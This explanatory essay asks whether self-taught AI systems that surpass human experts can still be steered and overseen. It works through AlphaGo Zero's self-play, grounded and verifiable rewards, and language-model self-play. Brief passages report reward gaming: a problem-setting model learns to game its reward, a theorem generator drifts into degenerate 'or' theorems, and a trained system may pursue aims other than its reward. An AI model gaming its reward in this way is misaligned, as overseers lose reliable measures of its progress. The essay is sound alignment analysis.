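# Whether AI systems that learn beyond human knowledge can be steered by human values and oversight

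## The question, the terms and the argument in six steps

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can learn from people or from experience. Learning from people means training on text, game records, demonstrations and ratings that people have made, which researchers call human data. Learning from experience means acting, observing what happens and adjusting. Systems that learn from experience can surpass the best human experts. For example, programs that practised against copies of themselves now play chess and Go better than any person.

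Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Much of that work relies on people judging what the system produces, first to train it and later to check it. People lose part of this ability once the system's skill exceeds their own. The question is whether they can still decide what such a system aims at, and notice and correct it when it goes wrong.

### Reinforcement learning

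Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. When a program learns Go this way, the program is the agent. On each turn it receives the board position and takes an action, usually placing a stone. When the game ends it receives a reward, which is a number, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose moves. In modern programs the policy is a neural network that takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability.

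Suppose the program tries one move in a given position in 100 games and wins 40, then tries another move there in 100 games and wins 60. Training adjusts the network to make the second move more likely. In practice, the exact same position rarely recurs like this, so the network also has to apply what it learned to similar positions.

A game of Go can last two hundred moves or more, and it is hard to tell from the final result which of them mattered. Many programs therefore also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. If a win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns 0, the value of a position is the chance of winning from it. Suppose the program estimates that chance at 0.5, then at 0.7 after its move and the opponent's reply. The first estimate was probably too low, and the program can move it part of the way towards the second (a tenth of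 the way gives 0.52) without waiting for the game to finish. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, published this method in 1988 under the name temporal difference learning.

Because the value function estimates future reward, the agent can accept a loss now for a gain later, as when a player gives up a few stones to win a larger area. The procedure does not depend on what a human player would think of the sacrifice. The designer conveys the purpose mainly through the reward, and more practice will not correct a wrong reward.

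### Where the training signal comes from

Go is an easy case, and comparing it with a harder one helps to show why. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by Sutton and David Silver, who for years led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, describes a health assistant. The assistant reads data from a user's wearable devices, follows sleep, activity and eating habits over many months, and adjusts its advice to long-term trends. Developers could train either the Go program or the health assistant on three kinds of signal.

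They could have it imitate people. The Go program would learn to predict the move an expert played, and the health assistant would learn to predict what a doctor would write. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, start out this way, by learning to predict the next word across a vast body of human text.

They could also ask people for ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters say which of a system's outputs they prefer, or give each a thumbs up or down. Developers train a second network to predict these ratings and use its predictions as the system's reward. Recognising good advice is often easier than writing it, so RLHF can produce work better than the rater's own. But the reward is still based on the raters' opinions, so advice they wrongly dislike will score badly even if it would have worked well.

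The remaining option is to measure consequences. Silver and Sutton call a reward "grounded" if it comes from the effects of an action and not from a person's opinion of the action beforehand. For the Go program, the grounded reward is the result of the game. For the health assistant, they suggest some combination of resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels.

Silver and Sutton argue for grounded rewards because a rater judges an action before its effects are known, so an agent that learns from ratings cannot discover strategies that the rater undervalues. They call this limit an "impenetrable ceiling". Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, illustrates the point with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The experts commenting on the second game thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake, but it later proved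 to be a key to the win. Raters with the same instincts might have trained AlphaGo not to play it.

Human judgement can still form part of a grounded reward. Silver and Sutton count a user's report that a headache has gone, or that a cake tasted good, as grounded because it describes a consequence. They object to judgements made before the consequences are known, as when an expert rates a cake recipe without tasting the cake.

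Real systems mix these signals. Developers train language models first by imitation, then with ratings, and increasingly by letting the model run the code it has written and learn from the results. The question therefore already applies to ordinary commercial models, to the extent that measured results shape them.

### Two companies built on the idea

Silver and Sutton have each founded a company that aims to go much further. Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April it raised 1.1 billion dollars at a valuation of 5 billion. This was Europe's largest seed round (a company's first major funding) to date, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*. The UK's state-owned British Business Bank contributed 20 million dollars to the round, and the government's Sovereign AI fund invested an undisclosed amount.

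The company wants to build what it calls a superlearner. In the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, Josephine Kant of Sovereign AI describes a superlearner as a system that discovers new knowledge from its own experience, "rather than ours". *Ineffable Intelligence*, by Sequoia Capital, one of the investors that led the funding round, goes further and describes a system that keeps discovering knowledge and skills "without relying on human data". Learning without human data would remove imitation as well as ratings, so the system would also lose whatever it could pick up about human concerns from reading what people have written.

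Sutton founded his company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reported its launch in July and its hope of one day building an agent that runs on 20 watts of power. The lab wants algorithms that learn in real time without storing or replaying data, according to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet*. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two said they want this because they think the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it has learned.

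Oak Lab plans to build an agent that never stops learning, so the agent may behave differently in June from how it did when people tested it in March. Oversight of a self-taught Go program doesn't have this problem, because developers can stop training the program, test it and then leave it unchanged. The two companies' funding and plans show that well-resourced people are trying to build systems that learn beyond human knowledge, though not that the approach will work.

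### Steering, evaluating and overseeing

People often conflate three activities when they talk about keeping AI "under control". Steering is setting or changing what a system aims at. Evaluating is judging a piece of its work. Oversight is watching and judging what the system does, with the power to correct or stop it.

All three are manageable with the Go program. A developer who wants a teaching partner instead of a champion can steer it by rewarding close games against beginners. Even a professional may be unable to evaluate a single move, as happened with the 37th move, but the rules are enough to evaluate a finished game. Oversight hardly matters because a badly played game hurts nobody.

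In the case of the health assistant, they can occur separately. A doctor might see that its advice is bad but be unable to change the aim that produced it. The company might be able to switch the assistant off at any time but not know when it should. The developers might even set exactly the right aim without anyone, themselves included, being able to confirm it.

The two cases define success differently. The rules of Go determine who won, so the players agree on the result. Health has no such rule. Resting heart rate, sleep and activity are signs of health, but all of them can improve while health does not. Beta blockers, a common class of heart medicine, slow people's pulse without making them fitter, and sleeping pills can lengthen sleep without making it good. Better sensors would solve only part of the problem, because people disagree about how much pleasure from food an extra year of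 life is worth, and one person may answer differently at thirty and at sixty. Some of the effects that matter most also take decades to appear, long after the assistant has learned from this month's readings.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge the gap. They write that earlier reinforcement learning mastered closed problems with "singular, precisely defined rewards" but did not extend to open-ended problems, which have many rewards that seem ill-defined. They propose using people's feedback to keep adjusting the reward.

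### The argument

The case for doubting that people can steer such systems has six premises.

1. A system that learns from experience it generates itself can exceed human expertise.
2. It can do so outside games.
3. People then cannot reliably judge its work by looking at it.
4. Rewards measured from the world do not fully express what people want.
5. A system that learns from those rewards may come to pursue something else.
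6. Neither aids for human judges nor later correction reliably closes the gap.

The conclusion is that people cannot count on being able to steer such systems. This is weaker than a prediction of disaster. A self-taught health assistant might serve its users very well, and the conclusion would still hold if nobody had good reason to expect that.

Every premise is open to dispute, but some are harder to dispute than others. After AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, it is hard to deny that a system can surpass human experts by learning from experience it generates itself. People dispute how much a board game proves, since its rules are fully known and practice games are very easy to generate.

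The rest of the argument matters little in practice unless the same thing can happen outside games. Silver and Sutton point to mathematics, where DeepMind's AlphaProof began with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more, using a proof-checking program to test them. Medicine has no proof checker, and a drug trial cannot be hurried. Silver and Sutton also note that physical experiments are slow, and suggest that this may naturally limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

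The 37th move is good evidence that experts can misjudge superior work when they look at it. It is weaker evidence that they cannot judge such work at all, because they could still see who won the game. So how much the third premise matters depends on the field and on whether a clear result arrives soon enough to be useful.

The health assistant example shows why a reward based on a few measurements doesn't capture everything a person wants. A critic can accept this and reply that the reward only has to be good enough, and that people can revise it as they learn where it fails.

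The fifth premise does not follow from the fourth, though it may seem to. A reward is a number that developers use in training, and the finished system need not have that number as its aim. An assistant that learned from heart-rate readings might come to pursue low readings, the user's fitness or the user's approval, and all of these could earn the same score during training. A system could therefore end up with harmless or harmful aims whether or not its reward was flawed. Defending the premise requires evidence about what trained systems do in new situations, as well as examples of bad rewards.

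The last premise covers two kinds of remedy. People might get help with judging, such as from other AI systems that look for errors in the work, or they might let the system act, watch the results and correct it afterwards. Silver and Sutton favour correction. They expect that people can often repair a misaligned reward step by step, much as they revise the goals they set for one another when they see someone gaming those goals, but they add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also concede that agents which act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human data may make systems harder to interpret. Two of the strongest advocates of learning from experience therefore accept most of the first three premises and part of the fourth. They disagree with the argument mainly about whether correction would come in time.

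## How a program that plays itself becomes stronger than any person

The best evidence for the first premise, that a self-taught system can exceed human expertise, comes from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, and its successor AlphaZero. Both learned by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which the system plays against copies of itself. The method is simple enough to work through by hand on a small example, which shows why human skill doesn't limit how strong the system can become.

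### The network and the search

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. Given a board position s, the network produces the probability of playing each move, p (the policy), and an estimate v of how the game will end for the player whose turn it is (the value). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) scores a win as +1 and a loss as −1, so v = 0 means an even position and v = 0.2 means a 60% chance of winning. Before training, the network's internal settings are random, so its outputs are useless.

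The search looks ahead by trying out moves and replies. In training, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations before each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows one line of moves until it reaches a position the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses v to update its records for every move along the line. The program flips the sign of v for the opponent's moves, since a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

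For each move a in a position s, the program records:

- P(s,a), the probability that the network gave the move
- N(s,a), the number of simulations that have tried it
- Q(s,a), the average value that those simulations found

At every step, the simulation takes the move with the highest score:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √ΣN / (1 + N(s,a))

ΣN is the number of simulations that have tried any move from s, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves with a high probability and few visits.

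### A worked example

Suppose Black has three plausible moves. Move A captures two stones, move B strengthens a weak group, and move C starts something new in a far corner. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let c be 1, and let Q be 0 for any move that no simulation has tried.

Every score starts at 0, so suppose the program breaks the tie by trying A. The network rates the position after the capture at +0.1 for Black. A still has the highest score on the second simulation, so the search follows it again and gets one move further, to a White counterattack. The network rates that position at −0.3 for Black, which lowers A's average to −0.1. B now has the highest score. For simplicity, assume that every simulation through B returns +0.4.

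| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.17 | B |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.30 | B |
| 11 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.32 | A |

After ten simulations, A has two visits, B has eight and C has none. The eleventh would return to A, whose exploration bonus grew while the search was visiting B. The search therefore tries a move again even if it looked bad early on.

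The search's recommendation, π, is each move's share of the visits: 0.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for C. The network on its own had put A well ahead. The search put B ahead of A by applying the same network one reply later, when the counterattack was already on the board and the network no longer had to predict it.

### Copying the search into the network

The program plays both sides of a game in this way, with a fresh search before every move. At the end, the rules determine the result, z. Every position in the game then becomes a training example, consisting of the position s, the search's recommendation π, and z as seen by the player to move. Training adjusts the network's settings, θ, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

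(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + λ‖θ‖²

The squared difference (z − v)² measures how wrong the estimate of the result was. If the network gave the example position a v of 0.1 and Black went on to win (z = 1), the squared difference is 0.81. Raising v to 0.2 would reduce it to 0.64.

The expression −πᵀ log p measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. It is the sum, over all moves, of π times the logarithm of p, with the sign reversed. In the example it is 1.07. If training changed the network's probabilities to 0.3, 0.65 and 0.05, it would fall to 0.59. Its lowest possible value is 0.50, when p equals π. The remaining term, λ‖θ‖², where λ is a constant, is a small penalty on large settings that discourages the network from memorising its examples.

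After training, the network gives B the highest probability before any search. The next search can then spend most of its simulations on White's replies to B, and may find a flaw in B that the earlier search never reached. In a 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, the roboticist Eric Jang describes this as moving the starting point. If the network learns to reproduce what a thousand simulations would recommend, another thousand simulations begin where the previous thousand ended.

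The search also lets the network learn from every move, including moves in lost games. Jang compares this with reinforcing whatever the winner did. Suppose two equally good versions play 100 games of 300 moves, and one wins 51 because it once happened to find a better move. Only that one move in 30,000 provides useful information, but copying the winner reinforces all its other moves too.

*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that the search improves on the network's moves as long as the network's value estimates are accurate enough. They are not accurate enough at the start of training, but the last few positions of a game are easy to learn from because the result is nearly settled. Once the network can evaluate those positions, the search can use them to judge slightly earlier ones, and the estimates gradually become accurate for earlier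 and earlier positions.

### Why human skill sets no limit

No human move appears in the loss. DeepMind tested how much this matters by training a second network of the same design on human games. It used almost the same loss, but with π set to 1 for the human's move and 0 for all others, and with much less weight on the value error. On the move part of its loss, such a network can do no better than predict human moves perfectly. AlphaGo Zero's targets come from a search that uses the latest network, so they improve as the network does.

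In professional games, the human-trained network predicted the move played 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network after three days of self-play. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating the player built on the human-trained network within its first 24 hours of training. Its network also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. So it had learned to judge positions from human games well without training on any, though it would often have played differently.

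The games it played in training also suggest that it learned in a different order from people. After three hours it captured stones greedily, as beginners do. It later found several of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to favour variations that professionals had not known. It learned ladders surprisingly late, though these long chains of forced captures are among the first things a human student learns.

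A program that learns by playing itself still has limits, but they don't depend on how well people play. A board game has perfect play, and no program can do better than that, although Silver and Sutton describe AlphaZero's ability to improve with more experience, larger networks and longer thinking as "potentially unlimited". The size of the network and the amount of computing also limit how strong the program gets.

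### What the programs achieved

Self-play was an old idea by 2017. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how Gerald Tesauro of IBM used it for backgammon. His program, TD-Gammon, began with random moves, and its first games could last thousands of turns, compared with fifty or sixty for people. After 200,000 training games, a version given only the raw board as input matched his earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Adding features designed by people made TD-Gammon much stronger, and a later version with such features lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

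AlphaGo Lee, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, also had human help, since its training began with expert moves. AlphaGo Zero had no such help. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and was stronger than AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. In the final match, this network played AlphaGo Master, which had learned from human games before self-play and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

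AlphaZero applied the method to chess, shogi and Go, with a separate network for each game but nearly the same settings throughout. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) first reported a 100-game chess match against the leading program Stockfish, played at one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. The full paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), reported a 1,000-game match against Stockfish with three hours per player and 15 extra seconds per move. AlphaZero also won matches by a large margin against a newer Stockfish and against one with a library of opening moves.

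| Program and training time | Opponent | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | AlphaGo Lee | Won 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | AlphaGo Master | Won 89–11 |
| AlphaZero (Go), 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version | Won 61% of games |
| AlphaZero (chess), 9 hours | Stockfish | Won 155, lost 6, drew 839 |
| AlphaZero (shogi), 12 hours | Elmo, a champion program | Won 91.2% of games |

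AlphaZero's short training times understate how much computing it needed. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate its games, so its nine hours of chess training would have taken one such chip about five years. Computing has since become cheaper and methods have improved. Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a few thousand dollars of rented computing can now produce a strong Go program, whereas DeepMind needed millions.

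The evidence that these programs surpass people is indirect, because no person played in any of the matches in the table, but it is still very strong. AlphaGo Lee had beaten one of the world's best players 4–1 before it lost 100 games in a row to AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero beat the best chess program many years after such programs had become stronger than people. The first premise is therefore true for board games.

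The programs' strength also depends on how they choose moves during a match. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it simply played the move its network rated most probable. When it also searched ahead through possible moves, its rating was 5,185. A lead of 200 points on the Elo scale means winning about three games in four. Training had made the network very skilled, but most of the program's margin over people came from looking ahead during the game.

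### What the method needs

Self-play worked this well because board games have exact rules, can be simulated with little computation, provide an evenly matched opponent and end in an undisputed result. Researchers have loosened some of these conditions, and the results show roughly how much each one matters.

AlphaZero's search needs exact rules to work out what position each move leads to. MuZero, another DeepMind program, does without this knowledge. It learns a model that predicts rewards, values and good moves, and searches inside that model. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) report that MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. Search during play helped much less in the Atari games, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations.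 The researchers suggest that the learned model may have been less accurate there.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) supports that suggestion. It found that the model becomes less accurate when evaluating ways of playing that differ from those that produced its training data. This is a problem for the search, which is meant to find better moves than the program's usual ones. MuZero also removed the rules only from the search. It still practiced in the real game, which enforced the rules and reported the true score.

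*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists later variants of MuZero that can handle chance events, a continuous range of actions or a small amount of data. Each variant needed its own change to the method, so the board-game version does not carry over unchanged.

**Simulated games are fast and repeatable.** AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the program made roughly a billion moves, using 1,600 simulations to choose each one. If the health assistant had to wait three months to learn whether its advice worked, about 1.2 million people would have to follow its advice for a year to produce 4.9 million results. Even then, the assistant couldn't take a patient back to January to try a different diet, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search constantly returns to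 the same position to try different moves.

A program that runs only a few simulations per move may learn the wrong thing. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) notes that AlphaZero is not guaranteed to improve when the number of simulations is small. In the worked example, if the search had stopped after two simulations, both visits would have gone to A, and training would have pushed the network further towards the mistake. A variant called Gumbel AlphaZero changes how the search divides its simulations among the moves, which restores the guarantee for small searches. In practice, a small search can still be enough. MuZero learned to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man well with six simulations per move, fewer than the number of available actions.

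**An opponent of matching strength.** A player learns little from opponents who are much stronger or much weaker. Pollack and Blair (1998) tested this with a very crude learner in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*. They made small random changes to a copy of a backgammon network and, when the changed copy did better, moved the original slightly towards it. In some runs, both copies played against a fixed opponent. Learning was quick at first against a weak opponent but slowed as the network won more often, and it was very slow at first against a strong one. The learner did best when its opponent was its own current version, which kept its chance of winning near 50%.

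Self-play provides such an opponent automatically, but it can become narrow. Pollack and Blair recall that early self-taught programs tended to repeat the same kinds of games, which left them vulnerable to anyone who played differently. They think backgammon partly avoided this because its dice keep producing unfamiliar positions. Go has no dice, so AlphaGo Zero adds randomness. It mixes noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, and for the first 30 moves of a training game it sometimes plays a move other than the one its search visited most. This was enough for steady progress, though weak opponents built to exploit specific gaps have since beaten strong Go programs.

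Go players usually stop when both think the game is over, then agree which stones are dead. If they disagree, they play on. A program playing millions of games against itself needs a score that doesn't depend on agreement, so DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero with the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply to any board. These rules can produce strange scores if play stops early, because White stones that any experienced player would call dead still count for White if Black has not captured them. AlphaGo Zero therefore had to learn to capture such stones before the game ended.

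Without a reliable result, nothing corrects the value estimates. Jang described how this can happen by accident. If the program resigns every losing game early, it stops seeing finished boards, and the network can gradually lose its ability to evaluate them. These errors then feed into the search, which may recommend worse moves than the network would have made alone. DeepMind switched off resignation in 10% of AlphaGo Zero's training games to check that it was not giving up games it could have won. Those games also kept finished boards in its training data. The score itself can be unreliable in self-play with language models, where one model sets problems for another. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that progress stalls because the problem-setter learns to game its reward.

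### What people still supplied

The title of DeepMind's 2017 paper refers to mastering Go "without human knowledge", but the paper lists the knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did receive: the rules and legal moves, the scoring method, a network shaped to fit a square grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing important. AlphaZero did not use rotations and reflections, which do not hold in chess, and it still beat AlphaGo Zero. The programs therefore did not need people's knowledge of how to play, or even some of their knowledge about the board.

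People still decided what the program should aim for by choosing the game and defining a win. In chess, AlphaZero's designers also had to score a draw, and they chose 0, halfway between a loss (−1) and a win (+1). If they had chosen −0.9, training would have favoured risky attempts to avoid a draw. These choices were easy because players had settled the rules long before, and because the score covers everything people want from a game of Go.

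The algorithm would have worked just as well with a different aim. If a programmer reversed the sign of z, the same training would produce a program better at losing than any person. Its value estimates would grow more accurate and each version would be better at losing than the last, so the programmer could not detect the mistake from the training figures.

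## Whether self-taught skill reaches beyond games

The second premise is that a system can also exceed human expertise outside games. Most fields lack a test of success as clear as the rules of Go, which determine who won. Much of the research has concentrated on mathematics and programming, which come closest because a computer can check many of the answers.

### Does a rater's limit become the system's limit?

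Silver and Sutton think that human data holds a system back even when there is plenty of it, because a system that imitates people picks up their errors along with their knowledge. An agent trained on human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People outgrew each way of thinking by testing it against the world, which a system that only imitates never does. Training on human ratings lets a system go beyond what people have written, but only to ideas its raters can appreciate.

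Silver and Sutton argue, without experimental evidence, that judging an agent's actions in advance limits what it can achieve. In one passage they write that this "usually" creates a ceiling. In another they make the stronger claim that agents trained this way cannot go beyond existing human knowledge.

The weaker version is easier to defend, because raters' mistakes persist only if the raters share them. If each rater picks the better of two answers 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three raters will be right 78% of the time, and a majority of 25 will be right 98% of the time. Training a reward model on thousands of ratings averages out mistakes in a similar way, so the system can be better than any of its raters. But if the raters all have the same prejudice, as the commentators on AlphaGo's 37th move did, collecting more ratings only reinforces the mistake.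 A rater's limit therefore becomes the system's limit when most raters share it and nothing else corrects it.

### An automatic check in place of a game result

A verifiable reward is one such correction. It comes from an automatic check, or verifier, which takes a problem and the system's response and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. In mathematics, the verifier may compare the final answer with a known one or run a program that checks proofs. In programming, it usually runs the code on a set of tests. Like the rules of Go, the verifier determines the result without depending on whether a person likes the answer.

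Some checks are much stricter than others. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, checks every step, so a wrong proof can pass only if the checker has a bug. Software tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. Checking only the final answer can reward bad reasoning that reached the right number by luck.

A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same problem several times. It then gives each attempt an "advantage":

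advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each fail gets −0.58. Training then makes the passing responses more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Self-play in Go avoids this difficulty because one side wins every game, however badly both play, whereas a model working on a hard theorem may never find a proof.

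AlphaProof started with human proofs, but Silver and Sutton write that it proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That result put it level with very strong students but not ahead of professional mathematicians.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used verifiable rewards to train its model DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics written in ordinary language. In one version of the method, DeepSeek applied RL directly to a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Absolute Zero*). DeepSeek said that with the right incentives the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". People still supplied the problems and their answers.

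### Models that set their own problems

Zhao and colleagues had one language model play two roles, a proposer that writes programming tasks and a solver that attempts them. Each task involves a short program, an input and the output the program produces. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that would give a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. Running the code in Python shows whether the solver succeeded.

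The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds:

- 1 − s, if the solver sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails
- 0, if it always succeeds or always fails

The proposer's reward is therefore 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and 0.125 for one that it gets right seven times. As the solver improves, old tasks bring less reward and the proposer has to write harder ones. To keep the tasks usable and varied, the researchers discarded programs that crashed or gave a different output on a second run, and they told the proposer not to repeat its earlier tasks.

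The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input. They trained several models, including a code-specialised version of Alibaba's Qwen with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). This model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it had practised only on code. Its combined average for mathematics and coding was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 curated examples.

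The model was still far from expert level, solving a fifth of the problems in a 2024 American contest for secondary school students. The "zero" in the title refers only to the reinforcement learning, since Qwen had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. The gain depended heavily on the starting model. The same method added 13.2 points to a version with 14 billion parameters but only 5.7 to one with 3 billion.

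A proposer rewarded only for difficulty can write hard but pointless puzzles. Bailey and colleagues designed Self-Guided Self-Play to try to prevent this, and tested it on 3,323 theorems written in Lean. They started with a DeepSeek model already trained to write Lean proofs and gave copies of it three roles. For each theorem still unproved, the Conjecturer writes a simpler, related one. The Solver makes eight attempts at each original and new theorem. The Guide scores each new theorem for clarity and for relevance to the unproved theorem it was based on.

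The Conjecturer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by a difficulty score. The difficulty score is 1 − s, as in *Absolute Zero*, but it is 0 if the Solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. A theorem of ideal difficulty therefore earns no reward if the Guide gives it 0.

When the researchers removed the Guide, the Conjecturer drifted towards long theorems whose conclusions were strings of alternatives joined by "or". These eventually made up more than 80% of its theorems, compared with fewer than 10% of the originals. The Solver had more theorems it could practise on but proved fewer of the targets. The Guide's effect on the final score was small, though. Fitted curves level off at 67.1% of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and the researchers treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. Tying each new theorem to an unproved target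 seems to have mattered more, because a Conjecturer with neither targets nor a Guide did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

After 6.3 million attempts, the seven-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. The comparison is uneven because the small model had practised on those theorems throughout the run. It also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that were never proved with ordinary reinforcement learning, which is a better sign of progress.

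Human taste still shaped the result. During a long trial run, the researchers read the generated theorems, looked for flaws and changed the Guide's instructions to penalise them. The Guide does not learn, but they expect it would need to learn for the hardest problems.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The language models in these experiments had all learned from human text before they began to practise. If practice only brings out what a model has absorbed from people, human data might still limit what it can do.

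Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on a single attempt, and so a 99% chance of solving each within 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning then raises the single-attempt chance to 80% on one problem and lowers it to 0 on the other. The average success rate on one attempt (pass@1) rises from 2% to 40%, while the average within 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from 99% to 50%. The trained model is much more useful, but it can solve fewer problems than the base model when both get enough attempts.

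Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses explain little of this. In another set, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it could solve, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found that a model could gain new ways of reasoning by learning from a stronger model's solutions.

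*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on grade-school mathematics. A model got 29 problems right only after reinforcement learning, but the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. Longer training did modestly improve reasoning.

One explanation, from Cai and colleagues, is that a model that never solves a problem has no success to reinforce. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points. They then added a few worked solutions from a teacher model before the reinforcement learning, chosen for problems at the edge of each model's ability. With this outside help, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models.

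In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch without a teacher, so they controlled everything it had seen. The model learned to rewrite strings of letters using rules. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". It had to reduce long strings to a single letter within a fixed length of output. Applying one rule at a time took too much space on the harder strings, so the model needed shortcuts that its earlier training had not included, such as turning "bae" straight into "a".

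At the two hardest levels, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem, but after reinforcement learning it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and became more common than single-rule steps at around 12,500, so a short run would have missed most of the change. Abdulsalam and colleagues also found shortcuts when they trained an existing language model to simplify logic circuits. On 7 of 9 test circuits, the model correctly used a shortcut that training had never required.

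These shortcuts were new combinations of rules the model already had, and the problems were hard only because of the limit on length. This kind of novelty is narrow, but mathematicians also build long arguments from familiar steps and then reuse those arguments as single steps.

Two other studies offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that applying reinforcement learning directly to a model partway through its initial training raised the share of problems it solved, both in one try and within 32 tries. *KARL* (2026) found that a search agent did better with two tries after reinforcement learning than its base model did with 16. Yue's base models sometimes needed hundreds of tries to catch up, so 16 or 32 may be too few to show whether these base models would catch up too.

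*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests that both sides can be right because the effect depends on the starting model. Reinforcement learning can make a model solve a problem reliably if it already produces a whole solution sometimes, but a model that can perform each step and never combines them may learn nothing. In experiments on three small models, some performed every step reliably but still failed to improve. Reinforcement learning produced large gains after the models were given a modest number of examples of how to combine the steps.

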